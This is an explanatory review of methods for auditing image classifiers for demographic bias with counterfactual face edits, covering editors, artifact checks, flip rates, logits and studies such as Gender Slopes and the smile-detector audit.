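### Supplying the attribute separately

The GANs in these studies learned to make faces without any attribute labels, and the auditors looked for the attributes afterwards. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, preferred a network that handles the attribute separately from the start. An encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a code $E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the photograph from the code and the attribute value $a$:

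$$D(E(x), a) \approx x$$

The encoder could still store the person's gender in the code, and then changing $a$ would do nothing. To prevent this, a third network predicts $a$ from the code, and training penalises the encoder when the prediction succeeds. Ideally, the code then holds everything about the face except gender. The auditor keeps the code, changes $a$ and decodes the result.

Joo and Kärkkäinen, who audited commercial image-tagging services, doubted that this training was enough. Editing gender or race might still change age or smiling, because these attributes are correlated in the training photographs. They therefore supplied attributes such as age and smiling as additional inputs and held them fixed. They also pasted only the skin of the edited face back into the original photograph.

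Unlike latent directions or orthogonalisation, pasting guarantees that hair and background stay the same. It also limits the audit to changes in the face. A man with a feminised face keeps his own haircut, and the classifier's training data may have included few images with that combination.

The attribute value ran from −1 to 1 in training, but the audit used values from −2 to 2. Joo and Kärkkäinen describe the more extreme faces as natural and plausible, but the score could still jump at 2 because the face is exaggerated. An auditor should therefore check whether the result holds within the training range.

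### Editing by instruction

Most auditors would now use a diffusion model, which makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. An instruction-driven editor guides these steps with a photograph and a written request. The auditor only has to write the request, without needing labelled images or a training run.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited celebrity photographs with InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this type, using the requests "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman". One setting, which they set to 1.8, keeps the result close to the photograph. Another, which they set to 7.5, makes the editor follow the request more strongly.

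These settings involve a trade-off. An editor that stays very close to the photograph may not make the requested change, while one that follows the request too closely may turn the person into someone else. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) examine this trade-off in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* and argue that text alone is often too imprecise. They add a code that describes the person's general appearance and stays fixed during the edit. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) uses a similar combination, a diffusion autoencoder, to edit CelebA faces.

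Another approach is to ask the editor to change one attribute and keep the others the same. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, used requests such as "Turn this young person into a young man while keeping other attributes unchanged." They found that editing preserved much more of the photograph than describing it in words and generating a new one from the description, which often changed the pose or camera angle. But the editor may still change other attributes despite the request.

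Recent editors still don't reliably change only one attribute. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the instruction "add glasses" can also subtly alter a person's hair and skin. In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show an editor making a person prettier during an unrelated edit, and they try to confine changes to the relevant part of the picture. Prettier faces would ruin an audit of a classifier for "attractive", since the score might rise after any edit.

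Editors have improved, however. Chen and colleagues compared several on four test sets, using an automatic rating of edit quality from 0 to 10. InstructPix2Pix averaged 2.43, while two editors from 2025, FLUX.1 Kontext and BAGEL, averaged 5.21 and 5.80. Pairs made with a newer editor should therefore be better than those of Jung and colleagues. It is hard to say how much better, because the test sets contain many kinds of images and the rating also depends on whether the editor made the requested edit.

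Chen and colleagues then trained FLUX.1 Kontext to make the requested edits while changing as little else as possible. A vision-language model compared each edited image with the original and listed any missing edits and any unrequested changes. Training rewarded the editor for keeping both lists short. On 600 test edits, the pixels outside the target area changed 8.4 percent less than before training, so more than 90 percent of the unwanted change remained.

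When training rewarded the editor only for avoiding unrequested changes, it ended up producing noise, and the vision-language model listed no unrequested changes in that noise. An auditor who relies on such a model for quality control could miss similar failures.

### Attributes that move together

The typical failure of all the tools that learn from photographs is that attributes that often occur together in the photographs also tend to change together in the edits. In Denton and colleagues' audit, adding makeup often changed the style or colour of the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard, although they had tried to prevent this by including the same share of men in the photographs with and without makeup.

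Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, although facial hair was one of the attributes their annotators rated. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. InstructPix2Pix tended to remove makeup when Jung and colleagues used it to turn women into men.

Every such side effect is a new confounder. If earrings help a gender classifier recognise women, it will do better on the generated dark-skinned women than on real ones without earrings, and the audit will understate the classifier's errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after the annotators had finished, so they could not adjust for this confounder.

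Some side effects are arguably part of the attribute. Making a face look older often changed its hair colour or made it bald, and Denton and colleagues considered this appropriate. Jung and colleagues told their annotators to accept changes in makeup as part of a change of sex, rather than reject a pair for them. This was practical, but a change in the score could then come from the makeup, the jawline or the beard. An auditor should decide before editing which changes belong to the attribute, and describe the result accordingly.

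### How an artifact can move a score

An edit can also leave artifacts, which are traces of the editing process. Some are visible, such as smeared hair or unnaturally smooth skin. If a classifier associates smooth skin with youth, an edit meant to change only a person's hair can also change the score for "young" by smoothing their skin.

Artifacts too faint for people to notice can matter as well, because a network adds up small contributions from the whole picture. For small changes, the change in the logit $z$ is approximately

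$$\Delta z \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in the $i$-th colour value and $g_i$ is how strongly the logit responds to it. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values. Suppose an edit changes each by one step out of 255, always in the direction that raises the logit, and that the average response is 0.005. The logit then rises by

$$49{,}152 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.005 \approx 0.96$$

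That is enough to lift a score from 0.50 to 0.72, although nobody looking at the two pictures would see a difference.

This is a worst case. Researchers construct such changes deliberately to fool classifiers, and call the results adversarial examples. An ordinary editor's changes aren't chosen to fool the classifier, so most of their contributions to the score should cancel out. But an editor may change every image in a similar way, and the contributions that don't cancel will then shift all the scores in the same direction. Averaging over thousands of pairs won't remove that shift.

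### Checking the pairs

The most informative check is to have people rate every attribute in both images, including those that should have stayed the same. If $r_k$ is the rating of attribute $k$, the average change over $n$ pairs is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[r_k(\text{edited}_i) - r_k(\text{original}_i)\bigr]$$

Denton and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind but left large-scale ratings to future work. After a makeup edit, $\Delta_k$ should be large for makeup and close to zero for every other attribute. If half the faces gain a beard and the other half lose one, the changes can cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also report the average absolute change.

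The ratings can also help correct the result. Suppose a makeup edit raises the score by 0.05 and also lengthens the hair by 0.3 units. If each unit of hair length raises the score by 0.1, then hair accounts for 0.03 of the increase and makeup for at most 0.02. Balakrishnan and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of all the rated attributes at once. They also labeled faces by what annotators saw, so a face meant to be a woman counted as a man if the annotators saw a man.

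This takes many ratings, but they are cheap. For each of 13,000 images, five people answered each of eight questions, giving 520,000 answers. At 1.2 cents each, the answers cost about $6,200, and they took around ten hours to collect.

One of the eight questions was whether the face looked fake. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that people considered likely fakes or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was unclear, and kept 5,713 of 8,000. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a stricter test, in which people saw ten pairs of images and tried to pick the edited one in each. The 66 sets of answers averaged 5.15 correct, about what guessing would give. However, the unedited images had also passed through the generator, so the test could not reveal flaws that both images shared. A classifier may also respond differently to the two images even when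 people cannot tell which one was edited.

Some people's photographs are harder to edit than others, so discarding failed edits may leave a different mix of people from the one in the original photographs. In CelebA, annotators rejected 80 percent of Jung and colleagues' edits of men but 57 percent of their edits of women. An auditor should therefore report the rejection rate for each group. Discarding images before looking at their scores is also wise, because an auditor who has seen the scores may be tempted to keep the pairs that confirm a suspicion.

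Edits that should change nothing can expose invisible artifacts that ratings and realism tests may miss. Rasal and colleagues put an image through the editing process without changing any attribute and measure how far the result differs from the original. They also make an edit, undo it, and measure the difference again. An auditor can run the classifier on these images too. If the score for "smiling" moves by 0.06 when the editor changes no attribute, a change of 0.05 after adding makeup is weak evidence that makeup affects the score. It is better to compare the makeup image with the image edited without any attribute change than with the original, because traces common to both edited images then cancel.

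Artifacts specific to one kind of edit are harder to remove in this way. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested them in an audit of image-rating programs by applying the same change of brightness to the skin and, separately, to everything except the skin. If both edits lower the score by a similar amount, skin tone is probably not the reason. Xu also added a term for artifacts to the regression:

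$$\text{score} = \alpha_i + \beta \times \text{attribute} + \gamma \times \text{artifact}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the starting level for photograph $i$, $\beta$ is the effect of the attribute and $\gamma$ is the effect of the artifact. Xu measured the artifact as the share of skin pixels that the edit pushed beyond the range of displayable colours.

The extra term corrects only for artifacts that the auditor measures. On Xu's synthetic faces, no pixels went out of range, so the term made no difference. The term also fails if the artifact always grows with the attribute. Xu tried to make people look heavier or thinner by stretching or squeezing their bodies, but larger changes in width always came with larger distortions. A regression cannot reliably separate two quantities that rise together, and Xu concluded that this kind of edit cannot test for bias about body shape.

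## Measuring how far a score moves

After an auditor runs the classifier on a set of image pairs, each face has two scores, one from before the edit and one from after. The auditor can reduce these scores to a single number in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same classifier.

### Score sensitivity and flip rate

Let $x$ be an original image, $x'$ its edited version and $f$ the classifier's score. Score sensitivity is the average change over $n$ pairs:

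$$S = E[f(x') - f(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\bigr]$$

*Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the smile detector paper, used this measure for makeup, beards and other attributes. A positive $S$ means the edit raises the score on average. The value depends on how strong the edit is, so it means little unless the auditor also reports the edit's strength.

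The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. With $\hat{y}_t(x) = 1$ when the score reaches the threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_t(x'_i) \neq \hat{y}_t(x_i)\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Denton and colleagues also calculated $F^{0\to1}$, the share of faces without the label that gain it, and $F^{1\to0}$, the share of faces with the label that lose it.

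Suppose an auditor adds makeup to four faces and a smile detector gives these scores:

| Face | Score before | Score after | Change in score | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The score sensitivity is 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, only face B changes from "not smiling" to "smiling", so the flip rate is one in four. $F^{0\to1}$ is one in two, because only A and B started below the threshold, and $F^{1\to0}$ is zero. At a threshold of 0.95, no face flips, so a company using that threshold could truthfully report that makeup changed none of its decisions on these faces.

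A face flips at every threshold between its two scores, so B flips over a range of 0.08 and D over a range of 0.01. The flip rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore equals the average absolute change in score, which is 5 percent here. An auditor who has the scores but doesn't know which threshold a company uses can plot the flip rate at every threshold.

A high flip rate doesn't show that the classifier favours one version of the image. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* describes an audit of a classifier for "attractive" that subtracts one kind of flip from the other, with both expressed as shares of all the images:

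$$\text{net flips} = P(0 \to 1) - P(1 \to 0)$$

Brightening the photographs flipped 19.2 percent of the labels, but about half of the flips went in each direction, so the net figure was −0.001. Giving people brown hair and pale skin flipped a similar share, 18.6 percent, but 94 percent of those flips were from "not attractive" to "attractive", so the net figure was 0.164. Brown hair without pale skin gave only 0.041, so most of the effect seems to come from the pale skin.

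The paper equates a net figure of zero with counterfactual fairness. That is too generous under Kusner and colleagues' definition, which is about individuals. A classifier that changes its answer for a fifth of people treats those people differently, even if equal numbers gain and lose.

Flip rates also need many images to be precise. Jung and colleagues measured flips after changing hair length in 160 photographs, which they had to mark up by hand. If 16 of 160 labels flip, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 percent.

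### Scores or logits

An auditor can also average the change in the logit, the raw number behind the score. If a classifier uses the sigmoid and returns only the score $s$, its logit is

$$z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

In the four-face example, the average change in the logit is 0.22. Face D's score moves only a sixth as far as face A's, but its logit moves nearly half as far. The sigmoid is flatter near 1, so a given change in the logit moves D's score less than A's.

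The choice between measuring changes in scores and in logits matters most when many scores are close to 0 or 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is much smaller than one from 0.50 to 0.67, but both change the logit by about 0.7. If a classifier is confident about nearly every face in the test, its score sensitivity can be tiny even though makeup strongly affects the logit. The same effect would change many decisions on harder photographs, where more scores are in the middle of the range.

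Logits are also better for comparing groups that start from different scores. Suppose makeup adds 1 to every logit. A woman's score of 0.95 would rise to 0.98, and a man's score of 0.50 would rise to 0.73. An auditor looking only at scores might conclude that the classifier responds to makeup much more strongly in men, when the only difference is the starting score.

Temperature scaling recalibrates a classifier by dividing every logit by a constant $T$, which also divides the average logit change by $T$. This preserves the ratio between two groups' logit changes but usually alters the ratio between their score changes.

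But logits can exaggerate changes that affect nobody. Raising a score from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3 to its logit, more than ten times the average in the example, but hardly any company would set a threshold between those two scores. A few faces with changes like this can dominate an average. If a service rounds a score up to 1, the logit is infinite and the auditor can't use it.

Logits are a sensible choice for studying what the network responds to, and flip rates at the threshold used in practice are a sensible choice for studying how the classifier's decisions affect people. Score sensitivity is a reasonable summary when the score itself has consequences, for example when a photo app sorts pictures by it.

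*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* also uses logits to reduce the bias found in the "attractive" audit. It describes retraining the classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between the logits of the two images in a pair. For brown hair and pale skin, net flips fell to 0.012, and accuracy fell only from 82.6 to 82.3 percent. A penalty on scores would have had little effect on confident predictions, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

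### Effects that cancel

Suppose longer hair raises the smile score by 0.1 for every man and lowers it by 0.1 for every woman. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the score sensitivity is zero, and an auditor might report that the detector ignores hair. With 70 women and 30 men, the sensitivity would be −0.04. In both cases, each person's score changes by 0.1.

One remedy is to average the size of each change and ignore its sign:

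$$S_{\text{abs}} = E\bigl[\,|f(x') - f(x)|\,\bigr]$$

This gives 0.1 for the hair example, whatever the mix of women and men. *DISCO* (2025) uses a measure of this kind for a classifier that labels objects as large or small. An object's position should not affect the label, so the test moves the object and averages the absolute changes in the predicted probability.

In the absolute version, random disturbances no longer cancel. If an editor's artifacts shift scores at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, $S_{\text{abs}}$ will be about 0.04 even if the attribute has no effect. The auditor should therefore compare $S_{\text{abs}}$ with its value for edits that leave the attribute unchanged. The absolute version also doesn't show whose scores rise and whose fall.

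It is more informative to compute the sensitivity within each group. For group $g$ with $n_g$ pairs:

$$S_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\bigl[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\bigr]$$

The auditor should then test the difference between the groups directly. If $v_g$ is the variance of the changes in group $g$, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

$$(S_1 - S_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v_1}{n_1} + \frac{v_2}{n_2}}$$

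A common mistake is to judge whether groups differ by testing each one separately. Suppose an edit raises the score by 0.05 on average for 100 women and by 0.03 for 100 men, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The interval for women, 0.01 to 0.09, excludes zero, while the interval for men, −0.01 to 0.07, includes it. These results don't justify concluding that the edit affects women but not men, because the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −0.04 to 0.08 and so includes zero. With 2,500 pairs per group and the same averages, the interval for the difference would run from 0.01 to 0.03, which would be good evidence of a small difference.

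### More than two versions of an image

An audit can vary an attribute across many values, not just add or remove it. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, ran a similar test on programs that score text. They replaced "he" or "she" in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and scored every version for toxicity.

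Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the average change in the toxicity scores of Reddit comments was between about −0.02 and 0.03 for any single name. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names (the range) was more than 0.10 for the average comment, and the standard deviation across names was about 0.02. The range is useful for revealing extremes, but it tends to grow with the number of versions, so ranges from two audits are comparable only if both used the same number.

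They measured changed labels in a different way from the flip rate. They compared the set of comments labelled toxic before the change, $A$, with the set labelled toxic after it, $B$, using the Jaccard distance:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Comments not labelled toxic in either version don't count, so this number can be large even when few comments change. In the four-face example, a threshold of 0.905 gives a flip rate of one in four but a Jaccard distance of 1, because no face was labelled "smiling" before the edit and one was afterwards.

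In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) audited a classifier that detects pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They generated 16 versions of each X-ray, combining two sexes with eight ages from 20 to 90, and calculated the variance of the scores across the versions and a flip rate averaged over all 16.

To test whether such measures detect bias, they deliberately biased the classifier by adding a fixed amount to the logit whenever the patient was female, which made it more likely to report the disease in women. This doesn't change the order of scores within either sex, so an auditor who only checks how well the classifier ranks patients within each sex can't detect it. The variance did reveal the bias, rising from 0.020 without it to 0.021 when the added amount was 0.5, 0.036 when it was 1, and 0.050 when it was 2.

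Ibrahim and colleagues also trained classifiers on data they had skewed by sex or age, increasing the bias in nine steps. On the original X-rays, a standard measure of prediction error rose in an average of 6.33 of the nine steps over repeated runs. It rose in 8.66 when they averaged it over the edited versions, but in only 7.33 when they used each patient's worst version. The worst-case measure depends on a single generated image, which may make it less reliable.

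Even the classifier without added bias had a flip rate of 14.3 percent. The classifier may rely on age and sex, or the generator may have changed something else in the X-rays, and the flip rate can't distinguish the two. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their measures are only as good as the generator. The comparison between classifiers is easier to trust because they all received the same images.

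### The smile-detector audit

Denton and colleagues measured the score sensitivity and flip rates of their smile detector. For each attribute, they moved the codes of generated faces by up to one unit each way along that attribute's latent direction.

These directions could also have changed the smile. Women in CelebA smile more often than men, for instance, so a makeup direction could easily include some smiling. Denton and colleagues therefore fitted each direction on faces with and without the attribute, with the same share smiling in both groups. They then checked that the mouths stayed the same in the edited faces. For "high cheekbones" the mouth clearly changed, so they set that result aside because it could not show whether the classifier was biased.

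They singled out six attributes as relevant to fairness. The table compares the flip rates after a one-unit edit with the detector's error rates on real photographs. In the last two columns, the first number is for photographs without the attribute and the second for photographs with it.

| Attribute added | "Smiling" to "not smiling" | "Not smiling" to "smiling" | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
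|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% | 17.7% → 13.4% | 8.2% → 6.5% |
| Stubble ("5 o'clock shadow") | 11.8% | 2.2% | 14.7% → 12.0% | 6.8% → 8.1% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% → 10.5% | 6.7% → 13.0% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% → 15.3% | 11.7% → 6.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% | 12.3% → 19.0% | 9.8% → 4.1% |
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% | 12.1% → 17.5% | 11.3% → 4.2% |

For makeup, lipstick and facial hair, the edits and the real photographs give consistent results. Adding lipstick makes the detector more likely to classify a face as smiling, and in real photographs it wrongly detects smiles more often and misses them less often when people wear lipstick. This makes it more plausible that lipstick, or something that changes with it, influences the detector. The two kinds of evidence aren't fully independent, though. Denton and colleagues trained both the detector and the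 generator on CelebA, and their makeup edits sometimes also changed hair or beards.

The results for age, however, conflict. Making a face younger mostly turned "smiling" into "not smiling", so the detector should miss more smiles among young people, but in the photographs it missed fewer. Young and old people in CelebA differ in many ways besides age, and one of these differences may outweigh the effect of age.

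The sizes of the flip rates are harder to interpret than their directions. One unit is a distance in the generator's code, and it may not match the usual difference between people with and without lipstick. More faces would probably have flipped if the step had been twice as long or if more scores had started near the threshold. The rates are also averages over all the generated faces, so they can't show whether makeup affects the scores of women and men differently.

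The average score changed almost linearly with the strength of the edit, so one number per attribute summarises this detector's average response fairly well within the range tested. The score for an individual face can still change unevenly, with most of the change in one part of the range.

### The Gender Slopes audit

Auditors of commercial services often can't see the network, and sometimes can't see low scores either. Joo and Kärkkäinen faced both limits in 2020 when they audited the image-tagging services of Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. These services return a list of labels for a picture, which can include occupations.

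They searched Google Images for 129 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many searches returned mostly men or mostly white people, so they repeated the searches with added words such as "female" or "Hispanic". They then made seven versions of a face in each photograph, with gender values $a_k$ evenly spaced from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine).

For each label, they calculated the share of the $n$ photographs for which a service returned it at each gender value:

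$$y_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{label returned for version } k \text{ of photograph } i\bigr]$$

They divided each share by the one for the neutral version, $k = 4$, and fitted a straight line through the seven results. Because the gender values are symmetric around zero, the slope of that line is

$$z_k = \frac{y_k}{y_4}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_k a_k z_k}{\sum_k a_k^2}$$

Here $z_k$ is a ratio of shares and has nothing to do with the logit. A positive slope means that a service returns the label more often for masculine faces, and a negative slope means more often for feminine ones. These were the largest slopes for each service among occupations and similar labels:

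| Service | More often for feminine faces | More often for masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Google | fashion model (−0.262), model (−0.261), secretary (−0.140) | blue-collar worker (0.056), spokesperson (0.040) |
| Amazon | nurse (−0.031) | attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |
| IBM | anchorperson (−0.213), television reporter (−0.155) | scientist (0.254), sociologist (0.213) |
| Clarifai | secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268), model (−0.211) | film director (0.342), machinist (0.192) |

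A slope of 0.254 means that IBM's service returned "scientist" roughly three times as often for the most masculine faces as for the most feminine. Google, Amazon and IBM all returned "nurse" more often for more feminine faces. Joo and Kärkkäinen suspect that the services learned such patterns from pictures on the web, and in their own image search for "nurse", 86 percent of the people shown were women. Some labels didn't follow the stereotype. IBM returned "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often for more feminine faces, and Clarifai returned "waiter" and "singer" more often for more masculine ones.

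They also made five versions of each face that ranged from Black to white in appearance. The services were generally less sensitive to this edit, although it produced the largest slope in the audit. IBM returned "woman orator" much more often for faces edited to look Black, with a slope of 0.69. Clarifai returned "beautiful" and "pretty" more often for faces edited to look white.

The slope differs from score sensitivity because it is based on how often a service returns a label, not on how confident the service is. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, says its service by default leaves out any label with a confidence below 55 percent. At that setting, a rise in confidence from 54 to 56 percent changes whether the label is returned, but a rise from 60 to 95 percent doesn't. Joo and Kärkkäinen tried using the confidence scores and found they made little difference to the results.

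Dividing by the neutral rate lets them compare common and rare labels, but it also magnifies small changes in rare ones. Imagine 10,000 photographs and two labels:

| | Most feminine | Neutral | Most masculine | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare label | 8 | 20 | 32 | 0.30 |
| Common label | 1,880 | 2,000 | 2,120 | 0.03 |

The rare label has a slope ten times as large, but the edit changes ten times as many results for the common label. To know how many people an effect applies to, a reader needs the rates as well as the slopes. If a service returns a label for only a handful of neutral faces, one or two chance changes can also shift the slope substantially.

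Four of the seven versions also lie outside the training range of −1 to 1. The slope formula gives more weight to versions further from the centre, so if the response is a straight line, those four versions contribute 93 percent of the slope. If gender had no effect from −1.33 to 1.33, but the label became 20 percent more common at 2 and 20 percent less common at −2, the slope would be 0.064, twice the 0.03 that Joo and Kärkkäinen required before they listed a label. Refitting the line to the three versions inside the training range would show whether a slope depends on the exaggerated faces, though the estimate would be less precise.

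The results describe the services as they were around 2020. IBM's service, which returned labels such as "scientist" and "woman orator", no longer exists. IBM stopped accepting new users in January 2021 and scheduled the remaining accounts for deletion that December. Amazon's service still runs, but with a different model. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Labels adds 600 new labels, including landmarks* describes an update that made some old labels secondary names for others, so a repeat of the audit would have to search both the labels and their secondary names. Amazon has let customers view its complete list of labels since July 2021 (AWS, 2021), so anyone with an account can check whether "attorney" and "nurse" are still there. Clarifai still offers a general image classifier, with more than 11,000 labels. Even if a label survives, its slope may have changed with the model, and the only way to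 find out is to run the edited faces through the current service.

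## Ranking attributes by their influence

In Denton and colleagues' audit, adding lipstick flipped more labels to "smiling" than adding heavy makeup did. But a one-unit lipstick edit may change a face more visibly than a one-unit makeup edit. An auditor therefore has to make the edits comparable before ranking attributes by how sensitive the classifier is to them.

### A common unit

Suppose one edit adds makeup and raises the average smile score by 0.12, while another adds a beard and raises it by 0.08. The makeup edit covers four standard deviations, from a bare face to heavier makeup than almost anyone wears, and the beard edit covers only two. (The standard deviation measures how much an attribute typically varies between people.) Dividing each change by its range reverses the order:

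| | Change in score | Range of the edit | Change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup | 0.12 | 4 standard deviations | 0.03 |
| Beard | 0.08 | 2 standard deviations | 0.04 |

The division assumes that the score rises evenly across the range. If the first standard deviation of makeup accounts for most of the 0.12, 0.03 understates the effect of ordinary makeup.

Standard deviations also depend on who is in the photographs. If a share $p$ of people have a yes/no attribute, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of people have the attribute and 0.14 when 2 percent do. If adding either attribute raises the score by 0.10, the change per standard deviation is 0.05 for the common attribute and 0.014 for the rare one. The common attribute explains more of the variation in scores across the collection, but the rare one changes an individual's score just as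 much. An auditor worried about individuals should therefore compare the full changes from "absent" to "present".

### Uncertain ranks

Two attributes can also swap places by chance, because the auditor tests only a sample of faces. The bootstrap estimates how easily this could happen. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the tested faces, allowing repeats, and recalculates every sensitivity and rank. After repeating this a thousand times, the auditor can report how often each attribute came first, second and so on.

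If two attributes have sensitivities of 0.040 and 0.035, each with an independent standard error of 0.005, their order reverses in about 24 percent of resamples. Ranking them third and fourth without comment would therefore be misleading. Each resample should keep all versions of a face together, because they show the same person.

The bootstrap covers only the luck of which faces were in the sample, not side effects that the editor adds to every image.

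### Overlapping attributes and interactions

When auditors estimate many effects at once with a regression, the ranking also depends on how they divide a person's appearance into attributes. For example, facial hair might have an effect of 0.06 and makeup an effect of 0.05. If the auditor records beards and moustaches separately, and nearly every man with one has the other, the estimated effect of each may be only 0.03. Makeup then moves to the top, although the classifier hasn't changed. It is therefore better to rank related attributes as a group.

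Some attributes matter mainly in combination. Glasses and grey hair might each raise the score for "old" by 0.02 alone but by 0.30 together. An auditor who changed one attribute at a time would rank both near the bottom. To catch this, the auditor needs four versions of each face, with neither attribute, each one alone, and both. The interaction is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{glasses}) - f(\text{grey}) + f(\text{neither}) = 0.30 - 0.02 - 0.02 = 0.26$$

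where every score is relative to the face with neither attribute. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, so auditors usually test only the combinations that they have some reason to suspect.

### Ranking the causes of gender-classification errors

Balakrishnan and colleagues used grids of this kind in 2020 to test whether skin tone caused the errors reported in Gender Shades. They made 1,000 grids of eight synthetic faces each, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and a male or female appearance. They discarded unrealistic and ambiguous faces, as well as those of children and teenagers, because the parliamentary portraits in Gender Shades showed only adults. This left 5,335 images, all labelled by human annotators.

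One gender classifier was trained on CelebA and another on FairFace, which was designed to be more balanced. On the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, both again made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on other women. But changing the skin tone made no consistent difference when sex and hair length stayed the same.

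To rank the attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each classifier. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gets an image wrong, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{17}\beta_j x_j$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the face has a certain characteristic and 0 otherwise. Facial hair, sex, hair length, makeup and skin tone had two variables each, expression had three and age had four. The left-hand side is the log odds of an error. Raising it by 1 would increase a 5 percent error rate to about 12.5 percent.

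Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by sex, hair length and makeup. Age also had a significant effect. The two skin-tone variables came last, with coefficients close to zero. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the portraits had misled auditors because skin tone, hair length and sex were correlated in them. They recommended training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas an audit based on the portraits alone would have led to a recommendation to add more dark-skinned women.

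This interpretation depends on three assumptions stated in the paper. The model must fit the data reasonably well, no relevant attribute may be missing, and the regression must not include attributes influenced by the one under study. The last assumption clearly fails for sex, which affects whether a face has a beard or makeup. The coefficient for sex leaves out any effect it has through those attributes, so we can infer little about its total effect from its rank below facial hair.

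The model also treats each attribute's effect as separate, which Balakrishnan and colleagues say they know "is not true". The gap between women and men varied with age, and the effects of skin tone and hair length were not additive. Skin tone could therefore matter for some faces even though its average effect is negligible. Hair length made little difference among men, perhaps because those with longer hair often also had beards.

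These interactions also weaken one claimed advantage of the method, that its results describe the classifier and so remain valid for any population. An average effect carries over to other populations if the effect is the same for everyone. But if hair length affects the score for women and not for men, its average effect depends on the proportion of women and men in the test.

The classifier's threshold can also affect the ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, most of the errors were on women, but 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. Raising a gender classifier's threshold reduces errors on one sex and increases them on the other, so sex could move up or down the ranking without any change to the network.

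All four authors listed Amazon Web Services as an affiliation. Amazon's program had done badly on darker-skinned women in the follow-up to Gender Shades, so the company had an interest in the finding that skin tone hardly mattered. The study did not test that program or any other commercial one, on the grounds that companies can change them without notice and nobody could then repeat the experiment. Muthukumar and colleagues had found a similarly small effect by retouching real portraits, which makes the result more credible, though the study covered only a few gender classifiers.

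### The follow-up on face recognition

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended the method to face recognition in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They started from 100 synthetic faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of gender (male or female) and racial appearance (white, Black or East Asian). They then varied each version's pose, lighting, age and expression, and paired the images. Nine people judged each pair, and their combined opinion served as the correct answer.

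Of the attributes that should not affect identity, pose and expression influenced the three face recognition models more than age and lighting did. All three models had their lowest error rates on white faces. When the two images being compared differed in age, all three did worst on Black men. One model did especially badly on Black women when the pose changed.

These results are compatible with the earlier study because the edits were different. Changing a face from white to Black in appearance alters its features as well as its skin tone. Hair probably isn't the explanation this time, since Liang and colleagues found similar patterns after removing it from the images. So skin tone can have little effect on a gender classifier while face recognition remains less accurate for Black people.

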